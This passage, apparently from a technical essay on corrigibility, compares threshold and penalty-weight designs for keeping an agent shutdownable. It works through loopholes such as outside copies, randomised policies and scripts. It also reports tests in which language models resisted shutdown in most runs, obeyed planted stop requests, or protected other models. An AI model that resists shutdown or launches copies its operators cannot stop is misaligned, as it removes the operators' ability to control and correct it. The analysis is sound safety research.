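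| Above 0.95, up to 0.99 | D to F | D. Continuous checkpoints | 50 | D |
| Above 0.99, up to 0.999 | E and F | E. Mostly verification | 10 | E |
| Above 0.999, up to 1 | F | F. Idle | 0 | F |

The threshold rule now selects B for a range of θ values, although no penalty weight would select it. The rule can select any action for which no alternative has both a higher task value and an equal or higher shutdown score. To select such an action, the designer sets θ equal to its shutdown score, which puts every action with a higher task value below the threshold.

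The main advantage, shown in the last column, is that mistakenly scoring the copies on outside servers at 10,000 makes no difference once θ is above 0.20, because the agent discards A before it looks at any task value. With a weighted sum, the same mistake left a choice between running the copies and doing nothing.

### What the rule guarantees

The agent's chosen action has a shutdown score of at least θ, whatever the task utility U_N is. This is because the agent picks only from the admissible actions, which all score at least θ, and U_N plays no part in deciding which actions are admissible. The guarantee holds even if U_N has no upper limit, a case where every fixed penalty weight fails.

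To get this guarantee, *Corrigibility as Constrained Optimisation* replaces the optimisation incentive with a weaker "robust optimisation incentive", under which the agent pursues U_N only as far as the constraint allows. Åslund and Carey accept that the agent may do very badly at its task in some environments. An error in U_N can still lead the agent to choose the wrong admissible action. If U_N overvalued D, for example, the agent would choose D at θ = 0.9, and the operators would have a 0.99 chance of stopping it.

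This assumes that the estimates of v_S are correct. If the outside copies have a true shutdown score of 0.20 but the agent estimates 0.96, they wrongly pass a threshold of 0.95. The third step makes such mistakes more dangerous, because it picks the action with the highest task value from all those that pass, and a badly wrong U_N may give its highest values to the actions that people would most want to stop. So the estimates need to be accurate for the actions that U_N favours, not just on average.

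The designer also needs a sound definition of shutdown. Suppose U_S is 1 whenever the agent's original program halts. The copies on outside servers then score close to 1, because the original can easily halt while they keep running, and A becomes admissible at almost any threshold. Carey and Everitt suggest that an agent that shuts down should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly hand control back to the user. They note that switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and say that this question has had little attention. The threshold makes the question more pressing, because the rule's protection depends entirely on what U_S counts as shutdown.

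### When no action passes

The guarantee also requires at least one admissible action. In the computing job, idling is always admissible because it scores 1. But if someone had already started the copies on outside servers, an idle agent would leave them running and might score only 0.20. If the link between the button and the agent failed, every action might fall below θ.

*Corrigibility as Constrained Optimisation* requires the agent to secure its shutdown ability even if this leaves no resources for U_N. This covers the case where every admissible action is useless for U_N, but not the case where no action is admissible. Carey and Everitt's constrained algorithm, which adds conditions about the operator and about harm from shutdown, has the same gap, because their proof that it works assumes that some policy satisfies all the conditions. A designer therefore has to specify a fallback for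 when nothing does.

Staying idle is simple and often right, but it is a poor choice when something already running needs attention. An idle agent won't recall copies of itself elsewhere, and one that has stopped controlling a power grid may cause the harm that people wanted to avoid.

The agent could ask the operators, who may be able to repair the link or may decide that a lower threshold is acceptable for an hour. But asking affects the people at the button, and the threshold rule assumes that the agent has no such influence. A designer would therefore have to restrict what the agent can say, perhaps to a fixed alarm.

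**The agent could take the action with the highest shutdown score.** If recalling the copies would raise the score from 0.20 to 0.70, the agent recalls them. This seems the best default because the agent keeps working towards the threshold's purpose. However, it is now maximising v_S and may use all its resources on tiny improvements. The designer could limit this by having the agent choose the action with the highest task value among those within, say, 0.02 of the best shutdown score. An error in U_N could then lower the shutdown score by at most 0.02. A fixed alarm would combine well with this fallback.

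If no action meets the threshold, the worst option would be to drop the constraint and maximise U_N. A programmer might allow this by accident by having the software return its best unconstrained answer in that case. An agent with several decisions to make would then gain from reaching a situation where no action meets the threshold.

### Betting that nobody will press the button

*Corrigibility as Constrained Optimisation* leaves to future work the question of whether the constraint prevents the "crazy bets" that Taylor described under causal indifference. In Carey's version of such a bet, a person has a finger on the button, and a press follows in 99% of such cases. Someone offers the agent a coupon that pays $1 if the button stays up. The coupon is worth about one cent, but an agent that gives equal weight to the two forced cases will pay up to 50 cents for it, if money is as useful to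 it after a press as before.

The threshold rule seems to make this bet worse. When the agent compares admissible actions, it considers only the case in which the button stays up, and in that case the coupon always pays. If its task utility counts money, it will pay almost a dollar for the coupon. However, the threshold makes the agent refuse a coupon if paying for it would use up resources it needs to keep its shutdown score at θ. Other agents could therefore take much of its money, but they couldn't push its shutdown score below θ by doing so.

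The same reasoning affects ordinary scheduling. Suppose operators shut the agent down at five o'clock every day. At four o'clock it can start a ten-hour computation worth 100 or a one-hour computation worth 20. If both pass the threshold, it starts the long one. At five it shuts down on command, and the unfinished computation is worth nothing.

Removing such bets altogether may be impossible. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* proves that no agent can robustly and coherently satisfy both a weak form of indifference to an event such as shutdown and a requirement to have sensible preferences between actions that make the event equally likely. Carey had made a similar argument less formally, that an agent that always gives some weight to a press will sometimes give it more weight than its beliefs justify.

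People disagree about how much these bad bets matter. According to a comment on *A shutdown problem proposal*, a later design, they are a failure to solve the problem, because the agent is supposed to accept shutdown without losing capability, and acting on false beliefs is a loss of capability. Carey was less concerned about cases where the agent already has all the resources it needs to shut down. For a threshold agent, that view seems right about safety, since the operators can still shut it down, but too generous about performance, since they also pay for the coupons.

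### More than one decision

Åslund and Carey state the rule for a single action before a single possible press. But a working agent makes many decisions, and someone may want to stop it after any of them. Carey and Everitt suggest treating the decision at each time step as the final action and everything the agent did earlier as the first action. Each step then has its own shutdown problem, and the threshold becomes a series of constraints, one for each moment when a press could come.

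The standard mathematical framework for planning of this kind is the constrained Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, the current state of the world and the agent's action together determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. The constrained version adds one or more costs and a limit on the expected total of each. The agent looks for a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) that gives the highest expected reward within the limits. If the numbers of states and actions are finite and the probabilities are known, linear programming can find the best policy. For shutdown, the cost of a step would be the chance that a press at that step fails, 1 − v_S.

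A designer can't simply copy the standard form, because a limit on a total lets the agent make up for a low score at one step with high scores at others. Over 20 steps, an average shutdown score of 0.95 allows 19 steps with a score of 1 and one step with a score of 0. An agent with a dangerous plan might need only one step in which nobody can stop it.

The best policy in a constrained process may also be random, which can let errors in U_N affect the agent's choice again. Suppose A in the computing job is mistakenly scored at 10,000, and the agent's shutdown score must average at least 0.95 over its random choices. The agent can run copies on outside servers with probability 1/16 and otherwise stay idle. Its average shutdown score is (1/16) × 0.20 + (15/16) × 1 = 0.95, which meets the limit, and its expected task value is 625, against 70 for hourly checkpoints. The agent therefore has a 1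 in 16 chance of taking the action the threshold was supposed to prevent. Carey and Everitt consider only policies without randomness, to keep their analysis simple. That restriction also makes a threshold agent safer, unless the designer applies θ to each action separately.

Many methods for solving constrained processes use a penalty weight internally, raising or lowering it until the policy meets the limit. In this example the weight settles at 12,500, where A and F tie. Unlike in an ordinary weighted sum, the designer fixes the shutdown score and the software finds the weight, so a larger error in U_N produces a larger weight.

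Applying the threshold to every action at every step avoids both kinds of averaging, but the agent then has to look ahead, because an action may meet the threshold and still lead to a state where no action does. The designer can have the agent work backwards from the final step, keeping only actions that meet the threshold and are sure to leave it an admissible action at the next step. This shrinks the set of admissible actions, and in an unpredictable environment it may leave none.

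The many-step threshold does not need the probability of a press. Taylor's formulation does, because it weights each forced case by how likely the agent's own policy makes it, and the results can be strange. In her ten-step example, an agent can make one paperclip per step, and a person presses the button once there are eight. The agent's score is the number of paperclips if no one presses the button, and the number of steps spent shut down if someone does. A commenter worked out that the stable policy is to choose at random at the start, with probability 5/9 of making paperclips until someone stops it and 4/9 of shutting down at once. By the agent's own measure this policy scores 50/9, or about 5.6, but its real expected score is 10/9, or about 1.1.

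Later work on many-step agents also deals with safety before the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a broad class of environments, no single reward signal can satisfy all five of the 2015 desiderata when the agent maximises the discounted sum of that reward. In these environments the agent sees only part of the world's state and can shut down permanently, with a reward of 0 from then on. The paper proposes keeping several reward signals separate and ranking them, so that the agent uses the safety signals to rule out actions before it considers its task reward. The threshold rule has the same structure, except that its agent needs only a sufficient shutdown score, whereas under a strict ranking no gain in task reward can make up for any loss on a safety signal.

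## Choosing the threshold and testing that it is met

Åslund and Carey argue that a suitable threshold exists in theory, but do not say how to find it. A designer can start from how reliable shutdown has to be over the agent's whole run, work out what this requires of a single decision, and add a margin for error in the agent's estimates of v_S.

### From total reliability to a threshold

A threshold that looks strict for one decision can be weak over many. Suppose each of an agent's 100 decisions independently keeps shutdown possible with probability 0.99, and the agent never regains the ability to shut down once it has lost it. The chance that the operators can still stop it at the end is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For a total of 0.95, each decision needs a probability of 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.9995. If R is the required total and n is the number of decisions, the threshold is

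θ = R^(1/n)

A simpler formula gives almost the same answer and doesn't assume independence:

θ = 1 − (1 − R)/n

If the allowed chance of at least one failure across 100 decisions is 0.05, each decision can be allowed a 0.0005 chance of failure. The chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the chance that all 100 decisions go right is at least 0.95, even if the failures are correlated.

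The connection between failures matters much more if the designer fixes θ first and then calculates the probability that a whole run has no failures. At 0.99 per decision over 100 decisions, that probability is 0.99 if one hidden fault causes every failure, 0.37 if the failures are independent, and 0 if exactly one decision fails in every run. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) proves a similar result for plans with several stages, such as maintenance schedules or courses of treatment, where the planner wants to limit the probability of exceeding a budget. In its smallest example, two plans each cost 0 or 1 at each of two stages, with equal chances. One plan uses a single coin toss for both stages and exceeds a budget of 1 half the time. The other tosses a new coin at each stage and exceeds it a quarter of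 the time. The two plans look the same when each stage is examined separately, so a designer who suspects shared faults should test whole runs as well as single decisions.

Whether the agent can regain the ability to shut down matters at least as much. An agent that has started copies on outside servers may never recall them all, but one that runs a job without checkpoints becomes easy to stop again when the job ends. Suppose an agent has a 0.99 chance of keeping the ability to shut down at each decision and, once it has lost it, a 0.2 chance of regaining it at each later decision. The operators can then stop it about 95% of the time in the long run (0.2/0.21), however many decisions it makes. Making losses easier to repair can therefore let the designer avoid a threshold of 0.9995, which only idling would meet in the computing job.

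Equal shares can also waste the allowance. If the agent faces the computing job 100 times at θ = 0.9995, it idles every time and achieves nothing. If it could divide the total allowance of 0.05 unequally, it could choose mostly verification (E) for 50 of the jobs, using 0.001 of the allowance on each, and idle for the rest, for a total task value of 500. Continuous checkpoints (D) would use up the allowance in five jobs, for a total value of 250.

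*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) uses a running balance of this kind for agents that must reach a minimum total on a safety measure, even if the environment behaves as badly as known limits allow. The paper proves that an agent that ignores the balance can do strictly worse, because its best final action depends on how much of that total it has already collected. With a running balance for shutdown, though, an error in U_N can lead the agent to use the whole allowance on its first job.

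Neither these formulas nor the agent's task utility can determine what R should be, and the task utility is the part that may be wrong. The right value depends on how much harm a failed shutdown could do, and people will disagree about it. Stating the requirement as a probability at least makes the disagreement specific. For this reason, Kim and Jang prefer a probability to a safety margin of a fixed number of standard deviations, which doesn't correspond to any stated tolerance for failure.

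### A margin for error

The agent compares θ with its estimate of v_S, which may be wrong. If the estimate can be off by up to m, an action's true score is sure to be at least θ only if its estimated score is at least θ + m.

Suppose that in the computing job θ = 0.93 and estimates can be off by up to 0.03. An action then needs an estimate of at least 0.96. Hourly checkpoints (C) have an estimate of 0.95, so their true score could be as low as 0.92, and the agent switches to continuous checkpoints (D). This lowers its task value from 70 to 50. If the estimate for C was correct, C met the threshold and the agent lost 20 units of task value unnecessarily.

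The threshold needs a margin even if the agent's estimates are right on average, because actions that the agent overestimates are more likely to pass.

Suppose ten actions each have a true shutdown score of 0.92 and a higher task value than C, and θ is 0.93 with no margin. The agent's estimate of each shutdown score is equally likely to be 0.03 too high or 0.03 too low, independently of the others. Only overestimated actions pass, so about half of the ten do, and the chance that at least one passes is 99.9%. The agent takes the passing action with the highest task value, which has an estimated shutdown score of 0.95 but a true score of 0.92.

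Smith and Winkler (2006) explain in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if no single estimate is biased. Kim and Jang point out that a test on estimated costs has the same effect, because it favours options whose costs the planner underestimated. Their rule, which limits the probability of an overrun, stayed within the budget in five test environments where a rule based on estimated average cost exceeded it.

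Two features of a threshold agent make the effect worse. First, actions with higher task value usually score lower on shutdown ability, so the best admissible action tends to lie just above the threshold, where a small error matters most. An action with a true score of 0.999 will pass despite almost any error, but the agent seldom chooses it. Second, the errors in the two estimates may share a source. An agent that fails to account for copies on outside servers continuing to run could overestimate both their value for the task and how easily it can stop them.

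Kim and Jang give a formula for the margin when the estimates come from independent samples. In terms of shutdown tests, with K actions to compare, N tests of each and a chance η that any estimate is off by more than m, it is

m = √( ln(2K/η) / (2N) )

They apply it to a trial of an app for cutting down on alcohol, with 349 participants and 17 candidate policies for sending notifications. At η = 0.05 the margin is about 0.10, so a nominal limit of 20% on overruns guarantees only that the rate is at most about 30%. For the six actions of the computing job, a margin of 0.03 takes about 3,045 tests of each action. For a million actions it takes about 9,700 tests of each, a small increase per action, but nobody could run that many in total.

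The margin covers only sampling error. If the test simulator leaves out network faults, more runs will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the error caused by that omission. Kim and Jang's guarantee likewise applies only to costs sampled directly, and doesn't cover errors in a model that predicts them.

Estimation error also limits how precisely a designer can control the agent. With perfect knowledge, setting θ to 0.95 selects C. With test results, C's estimate falls below 0.95 about half the time by chance. If the designer adds a margin of 0.03, and C's estimate may itself be 0.03 too low, only a threshold of 0.89 or less is sure to accept C.

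Two methods can reduce the selection effect without a larger margin. Smith and Winkler propose moving each estimate towards the value expected before testing. If jobs of a certain kind usually have a shutdown score near 0.90, an estimate of 0.95 from a handful of tests should come down, perhaps to 0.92. The other method is to choose an action using one set of tests and then estimate its score again from new tests. Luck in the first tests doesn't carry over to the new ones, so the second estimate doesn't have the bias of the first. This works best if the agent falls back on a much safer action after a failed retest. If it keeps retesting new candidates until one passes, the selection effect returns.

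### Apply the threshold to each action

A limit on the average shutdown score lets a randomising agent take actions that the threshold was meant to exclude, even if U_N is correct. At θ = 0.5 in the computing job, the best single action that meets the threshold is to run without checkpoints (B), which has a task value of 80. But a randomising agent can start copies on outside servers (A) 60% of the time and save hourly checkpoints (C) 40% of the time. Its average shutdown score is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.50, and its expected task value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 70 = 88.

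B would fail to stop in 40% of cases and the random policy in 50%, but 96% of the random policy's failures come from A, the action whose copies the operators may never find. If the threshold applies to each action, the agent can't use A at all, and it gains nothing by choosing at random. The best action in any permitted mixture is at least as good on its own as the mixture is.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the same weakness in language model training and calls it "safety compensation". The usual method gives each response a harm score, where anything up to 0 counts as safe, and requires an average of at most 0. Two responses with scores of −10 and 5 meet this requirement although the second is unsafe. In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average was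 already within the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training on the average made it no safer. When they instead penalised each unsafe response, without letting especially safe responses offset the penalty, the number of unsafe responses fell.

Some researchers prefer a limit on the average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) rejects a constraint on every single response as brittle, because training would have to target the worst possible response. Peng and colleagues also concede that finding a model that is safe on every prompt may be impossible, and their method aims for nearly all prompts. However, *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) reports that finding the best non-random policy under a limit on expected (average) cost is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case, though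 it gives efficient ways to get close to the best.

These objections are weaker against an agent that filters a list of candidate actions just before it acts. It doesn't have to adjust one set of parameters to suit every possible response, and in a single decision the filter is a simple comparison. Estimating v_S well for every action on the list is the hard part. An agent that plans many steps ahead faces more of the computational difficulty.

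Even with a threshold on each action, the agent can still randomise within a single action. For example, it could write a script that starts the outside copies with probability 0.6 and otherwise runs the job with hourly checkpoints. Launching the script is one action with a shutdown score of 0.50, so it passes a threshold of 0.5. To prevent this, the designer could require every outcome of the script to meet the threshold separately. This requirement should not cover every chance event, because almost any action has some unlucky outcome in which shutdown fails. It could reasonably be limited to random choices made by the agent's own programs and specific faults that the designer has reason to expect.

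### How many tests it takes

To estimate an action's shutdown score, testers can let the agent take the action in a safe copy of its environment, press the button, and check whether everything it started has stopped. They should fix the time of the press in advance or draw it at random. The threshold rule uses the probability of shutdown under a forced press, and testers will overestimate that probability if they press whenever the agent looks easy to stop.

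If N independent runs produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate, with confidence 1 − δ, is

1 − δ^(1/N)

*CORE-RL* (2026) uses this formula to certify agents in simulated control tasks, where about 45 clean runs are enough to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate after N clean runs is approximately 3/N (the rule of three), so 3,000 clean runs give a limit of about 0.1%.

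Conversely, the next table gives the number of runs needed to show, with 95% confidence, that an action meets a given threshold.

| Threshold (θ) | Chance that shutdown is still possible after 100 independent decisions | Runs needed if none fails | Runs needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 59 | 93 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.9995 | 0.95 | 5,990 | about 9,490 |

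Smaller tests can easily miss a rare failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates this risk for sets of prompts designed to draw harmful answers from language models. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries has a 73% chance of passing every prompt in one widely used set of 313. The largest set in the review had 2,100 prompts, and a model that passed all of them could still fail 0.14% of the time.

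*CORE-RL* recommends adding runs in stages and stopping early if the agent has no realistic chance of passing, which saves effort. But testers who may also stop as soon as the agent appears to pass need a stricter limit than the formula gives, because each extra check gives an agent that should fail another chance to pass by luck.

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of statistical certificates for AI agents on multi-step tasks, warns that such certificates depend on assumptions the audits don't test, and that changing those assumptions can substantially change the certified figure. A computing job that stops cleanly 3,000 times on a quiet network may not do so on a busy one. An agent may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

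Testers can check every action separately when there are only six. An agent that writes its own programs has no fixed list of actions, so testers would have to check its estimates of v_S on a sample. The sample should come from the actions the agent chooses, since it is most likely to have overestimated the scores of those actions.

### Shutdown tests on language models

The largest set of shutdown tests so far covers language models, none of which has a threshold rule. The models don't estimate a shutdown score before they act, so the tests can't show whether the rule works. The tests do show how to measure the probability that an agent stops, and how much that probability varies with the setting and the wording of the request.

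Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues on thirteen models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. Each model worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

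Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown cut GPT-5's rate of resisting shutdown to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4's only to 72%. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction gave shutdown priority even if it interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) note in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that most of the models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Developers normally use the system prompt for instructions that take precedence.

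Thorstad thinks these results are weak evidence of a general tendency to resist. They come from a single harmless task, most of the remaining resistance came from one model, and a team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining more clearly how to shut down. That seems a fair reading of the models' motives, but the sensitivity to wording is still a problem for anyone who needs a value of v_S, because a score measured with one instruction may be badly wrong for another. A partial remedy is to fix the exact instruction and shutdown command before testing and to use the same ones in practice.

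The *ShutdownMod* tests by Biyani and colleagues cover more settings. Each stop request arrives at a random point in a recorded session, so it is much like a forced press. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to verify that the request came from the trusted operator. Each of the seven models faced about 3,000 tests from each of three sources, combining 50 tasks or sessions with six wordings of the request and ten positions in the session.

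The results for the command-line tasks depend heavily on the setting. In the last two columns, the researchers removed the signature check. In the last one, they also hid an unauthorised shutdown request in a file or database result that the model read while working, so stopping was the wrong response.

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Registered a stop, with signature check | Failed to comply, no check | Stopped for a planted request, no check |
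|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 73.9% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 71.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 94.1% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 98.8% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 99.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 99.7% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 93.9% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The first two columns of figures don't add up to 100% because some replies, such as empty or malformed ones, neither stopped nor continued the task. Whether an agent meets the threshold can depend on how these replies are counted. Fable 5 never failed to comply by the researchers' definition, but it registered a stop in only 93.9% of tests. If U_S is 1 only when the agent actively shuts down, Fable 5 would pass a threshold of 0.93 but fail one of 0.95. If U_S is also 1 when the agent does nothing, Fable 5 would pass both.

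Without the signature check, Fable 5 failed to comply in 23% of tests and stopped for only one planted request, while Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always complied but stopped for 26 of the 32 planted ones. A model that can't tell who sent a request risks either ignoring a genuine one or obeying a planted one. The shutdown score measures only what happens after a genuine press, so testers should also count unwanted stops. The check doesn't guarantee compliance, since in the sessions recorded from real developers, 61% of the non-compliant replies came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

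Averages also hid large differences in failure rates between wordings. On the command-line tasks, Qwen failed to comply with 2.3% of requests worded as a task cancellation, but with 27.5% of those worded as a production emergency. In the developer sessions, its highest failure rate, 18.2%, was for a plain request to stop. The effect of timing differed between models and tasks. Qwen's failure rate on the command-line tasks fell from 21.6% in the first tenth of the session to 2.9% in the last tenth, whereas DeepSeek's on the software tasks rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. Setting also had an effect in a University of California study reported by Fortune (2026), where models acted to preserve other models more often when they had information that those models existed.

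A designer could handle this the same way as random policies, by requiring the agent to meet the threshold for every wording and at every stage of the work, not just on average. This takes more tests. If 3,000 runs are split evenly among six wordings, each gets 500, and 500 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate for that wording is below about 0.6%.

Even that figure is too favourable if the runs aren't independent. Fable 5 never refused or tried to continue in 3,000 tests on command-line tasks, which would put its rate of non-compliance below 0.1% if the tests were independent. But the tests came from 50 tasks. If the result depended entirely on the task, there would be only 50 independent results and the limit would be 5.8%. The right limit is probably somewhere between the two. Biyani and colleagues resample whole tasks for this reason when they calculate their uncertainty,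 and they warn that an interval of exactly zero doesn't establish that the risk is zero.

Two other language models rated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The command-line tests averaged 0.975 and the developer sessions 0.788, close to the 0.807 that the judges gave to transcripts of real use. The developer sessions are therefore probably the better guide to behaviour in practice, although the ratings don't measure whether the tested models themselves recognised the tests as tests.

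*ShutdownMod* measures only a model's willingness to stop, because the researchers blocked the commands that models tried to run. To measure the full shutdown score, testers would have to let the agent's earlier commands run in an isolated environment, send the shutdown request, and then look for programs, copies or hired services that were still running after the agent agreed to stop.

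## Using a penalty when the task utility is bounded

Most training methods have the agent maximise a single number, so a weighted sum of the task utility U_N and a penalty suits them better than a threshold does. The weighted sum fails if U_N has no upper limit, but Åslund and Carey allow it where the designer can keep U_N within known limits. Their robust optimisation incentive allows either design, and they derive how large the penalty weight has to be in the appendix to *Corrigibility as Constrained Optimisation*.

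### How large the weight has to be

Suppose that U_N always lies between 0 and 1. Let s be the action with the highest available shutdown score, p* that score, and p the lowest shutdown score the designer will accept. An agent that maximises v_N + k · v_S chooses another action b over s only if

v_N(b) − v_N(s) ≥ k · (p* − v_S(b))

The left-hand side can't exceed 1, because 1 is the whole range of U_N. Any action the agent chooses therefore satisfies

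v_S(b) ≥ p* − 1/k

and the right-hand side is at least p whenever

k ≥ 1/(p* − p)

With such a weight, every action that scores below p ranks below s, even if U_N gives that action the maximum of 1 and s the minimum of 0. For a task utility with range R, the condition becomes k ≥ R/(p* − p).

In the computing job, task values run from 0 to 100 and idling has a shutdown score of 1. A designer who wants a shutdown score of at least 0.95 needs a weight of k = 100/0.05 = 2,000. At that weight, the agent chooses continuous checkpoints (D), which total 50 + 1,980 = 2,030. Mostly verification (E) totals 2,008, idling (F) 2,000, hourly checkpoints (C) 1,970 and copies on outside servers (A) 500.

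The limit on U_N has to hold even when U_N is wrong, so it isn't enough for the designer to believe that task values stay below 100. It is safer to clip U_N, so that any outcome it scores above 100 counts as exactly 100. Clipping fixes the earlier case in which U_N mistakenly scored A at 10,000. At k = 2,000, A would total 10,400 without clipping, by far the highest total, but with clipping it totals 500 again.

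A drawback of clipping is that the agent treats a result worth 150 the same as one worth 100. The designer could set a higher limit, but the weight grows in proportion to it. If the task values in the computing job stay the same and the designer still wants 0.95, any limit above about 222 makes the agent spend most of its time on verification, and any limit above 500 makes it idle.

### Why the agent buys more safety than the designer asked for

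C already meets the requirement of 0.95, and its task value is 20 units higher than D's. The agent still chooses D because k = 2,000 is large enough for a much worse case, in which an action just under 0.95 is worth the full 100 and the safest action is worth nothing. For the task values in the table, any k between 40 and 500 would select C. But the designer would have to trust those values to find that range, and the worst-case weight is meant to avoid relying on them.

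The weight also applies to shutdown scores above the requirement. At k = 2,000, the agent values each extra 0.01 of shutdown score as much as 20 units of task value. It therefore values D's extra 0.04 at 80 units, and gives up 20 units of task value to get it.

The next table compares the two methods for several requirements. Each weight is the smallest that guarantees that the requirement is met for any task utility between 0 and 100.

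| Required shutdown score (p) | Worst-case weight (k) | Choice with that weight | Choice with a threshold at p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 125 | C, task value 70 | A, task value 100 |
| 0.60 | 250 | C, task value 70 | B, task value 80 |
| 0.95 | 2,000 | D, task value 50 | C, task value 70 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | E or F (a tie), task value 10 or 0 | D, task value 50 |
| 0.999 | 100,000 | F, task value 0 | E, task value 10 |

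The operators might well be happy with the results in the top two rows. Giving up 10 units to raise the shutdown score from 0.60 to 0.95 seems worthwhile. The fourth row is harder to defend, because the agent loses at least 40 of 50 units to improve the score by 0.01 or less.

### A weight that guarantees shutdown

Carey and Everitt ask for more than a minimum score. They want shutdown to follow a forced press with certainty, and their agent pays a penalty of k whenever it fails. If q is the chance that a policy fails to shut down after a forced press, their proof requires, for every policy with q above 0,

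k > max(2η, 1)/q

Here η is the absolute value of the best expected task utility that any policy achieves when the button is forced to stay up. A policy that sometimes fails to shut down has a total of at most η − kq, which is below −η because kq is more than 2η. An obedient policy incurs no penalty, so its total is its task value, which is at least −η by the proof's assumption. The obedient policy therefore has the higher total. The 1 in the formula matters only when η is very small.

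The second step doesn't always hold as written, because task utility can be far below zero. Suppose the best policy has a task value of 5 but fails to shut down half the time, and the only obedient policy has a task value of −100. Then η is 5, and the formula gives k > 10/0.5 = 20. At k = 21, the disobedient policy totals 5 − 10.5 = −5.5 and beats the obedient one. Defining η as the largest absolute task value of any policy, here 100, fixes this and raises the requirement to k > 400. Carey and Everitt define the corresponding quantity this way in their proof for utility indifference.

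With that repair, the formula is nearly the same as Åslund and Carey's, because task values between −η and η have a range of 2η, and q is the gap between certain shutdown and the policy in question. The bound for the computing job was as high as 200,000 because the formula uses 2η as the range. The job's task values run from 0 to 100, so η is 100 and the formula allows for a range of 200, twice the real one. If the designer subtracts 50 from every task value, the agent's preferences don't change, but η falls to 50 and the bound to 100/0.001 = 100,000.

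The smallest q matters more than the range. If the agent could also run a longer verification routine with a shutdown score of 0.9999, the bound would rise tenfold, even though the task would be no more dangerous. Carey and Everitt consider finite models and deterministic policies, so a smallest q always exists, but a designer would struggle to find it for an agent that writes its own programs.

Their bound for utility indifference is larger still, because its denominator is the probability that operators press the button and shutdown then fails. If operators press the button in one run in a hundred, that probability is a hundredth of the failure rate after a press, so k has to be a hundred times larger. Forcing the press removes this factor, so the designer doesn't need to know how often operators will use the button.

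### A bonus that follows the instruction

Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar bound by asking what the agent should prefer. In their model, the human tells the agent either to shut down or to stay on, and the agent then chooses whether to shut down and which task action x to take. They want the agent never to block a shutdown the human has ordered or cause one the human hasn't ordered. They also want its preferences about the task to be independent of its preferences about shutdown, so its utility must be the sum of a task part and a shutdown part.

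They prove that an agent can meet all these requirements only if the part of its utility that concerns shutdown depends on the human's instruction, since any fixed preference about shutdown would lead it to resist shutdown or cause it. They therefore add a bonus, γ, for shutting down or continuing to run, whichever the human has chosen.

| Instruction | Utility if the agent stays on | Utility if the agent shuts down |
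|---|---|---|
| Stay on | U_N(x) + γ | U_N(x) |
| Shut down | U_N(x) | U_N(x) + γ |

The bonus has to be larger than the largest possible difference in task utility. For task values between 0 and 100, γ = 101 is enough. If the human orders a shutdown, obeying is worth at least 101, and refusing is worth at most 100.

This is far below 2,000 because shutting down always works in their model. The choice is between a shutdown probability of 1 and 0, so the range of 100 is divided by a gap of 1. The gaps are smaller in the computing job, because the agent's first action only makes shutdown more or less likely. If the bonus were proportional to v_S, a γ of 101 would guarantee a shutdown score of only about 0.01. The agent would still choose C with the original task values, but an error in U_N could make it choose almost any action.

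Benavoli and colleagues also consider whether an agent could learn the switching bonus from examples of human choices. If the examples leave out what the human had ordered, the agent learns whichever preference is more common in the data, and will then generally either resist shutdown or cause it. Even if the examples include the order, there may be too few for the agent to learn that the bonus applies equally to every task. They suggest building the bonus in and having the agent learn only the task utility. That seems right for any penalty of this kind, because the designer knows what a shutdown order means and shouldn't leave it to training data.

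Several tasks in a row cause more trouble. With three jobs worth up to 100 each, refusing to shut down may be worth 300, so a bonus of 101 is no longer enough. The bonus has to grow with the number of tasks, and the designer may not know that number in advance. (An infinite bonus would cover any number of tasks, but the agent could then no longer tell a good task result from a bad one.)

The same applies to the penalty weight. An agent with 50 computing jobs ahead of it might gain 5,000 from one early action that makes it unstoppable. A guarantee of 0.95 then requires k = 5,000/0.05 = 100,000, and at that weight the agent would idle through every job.

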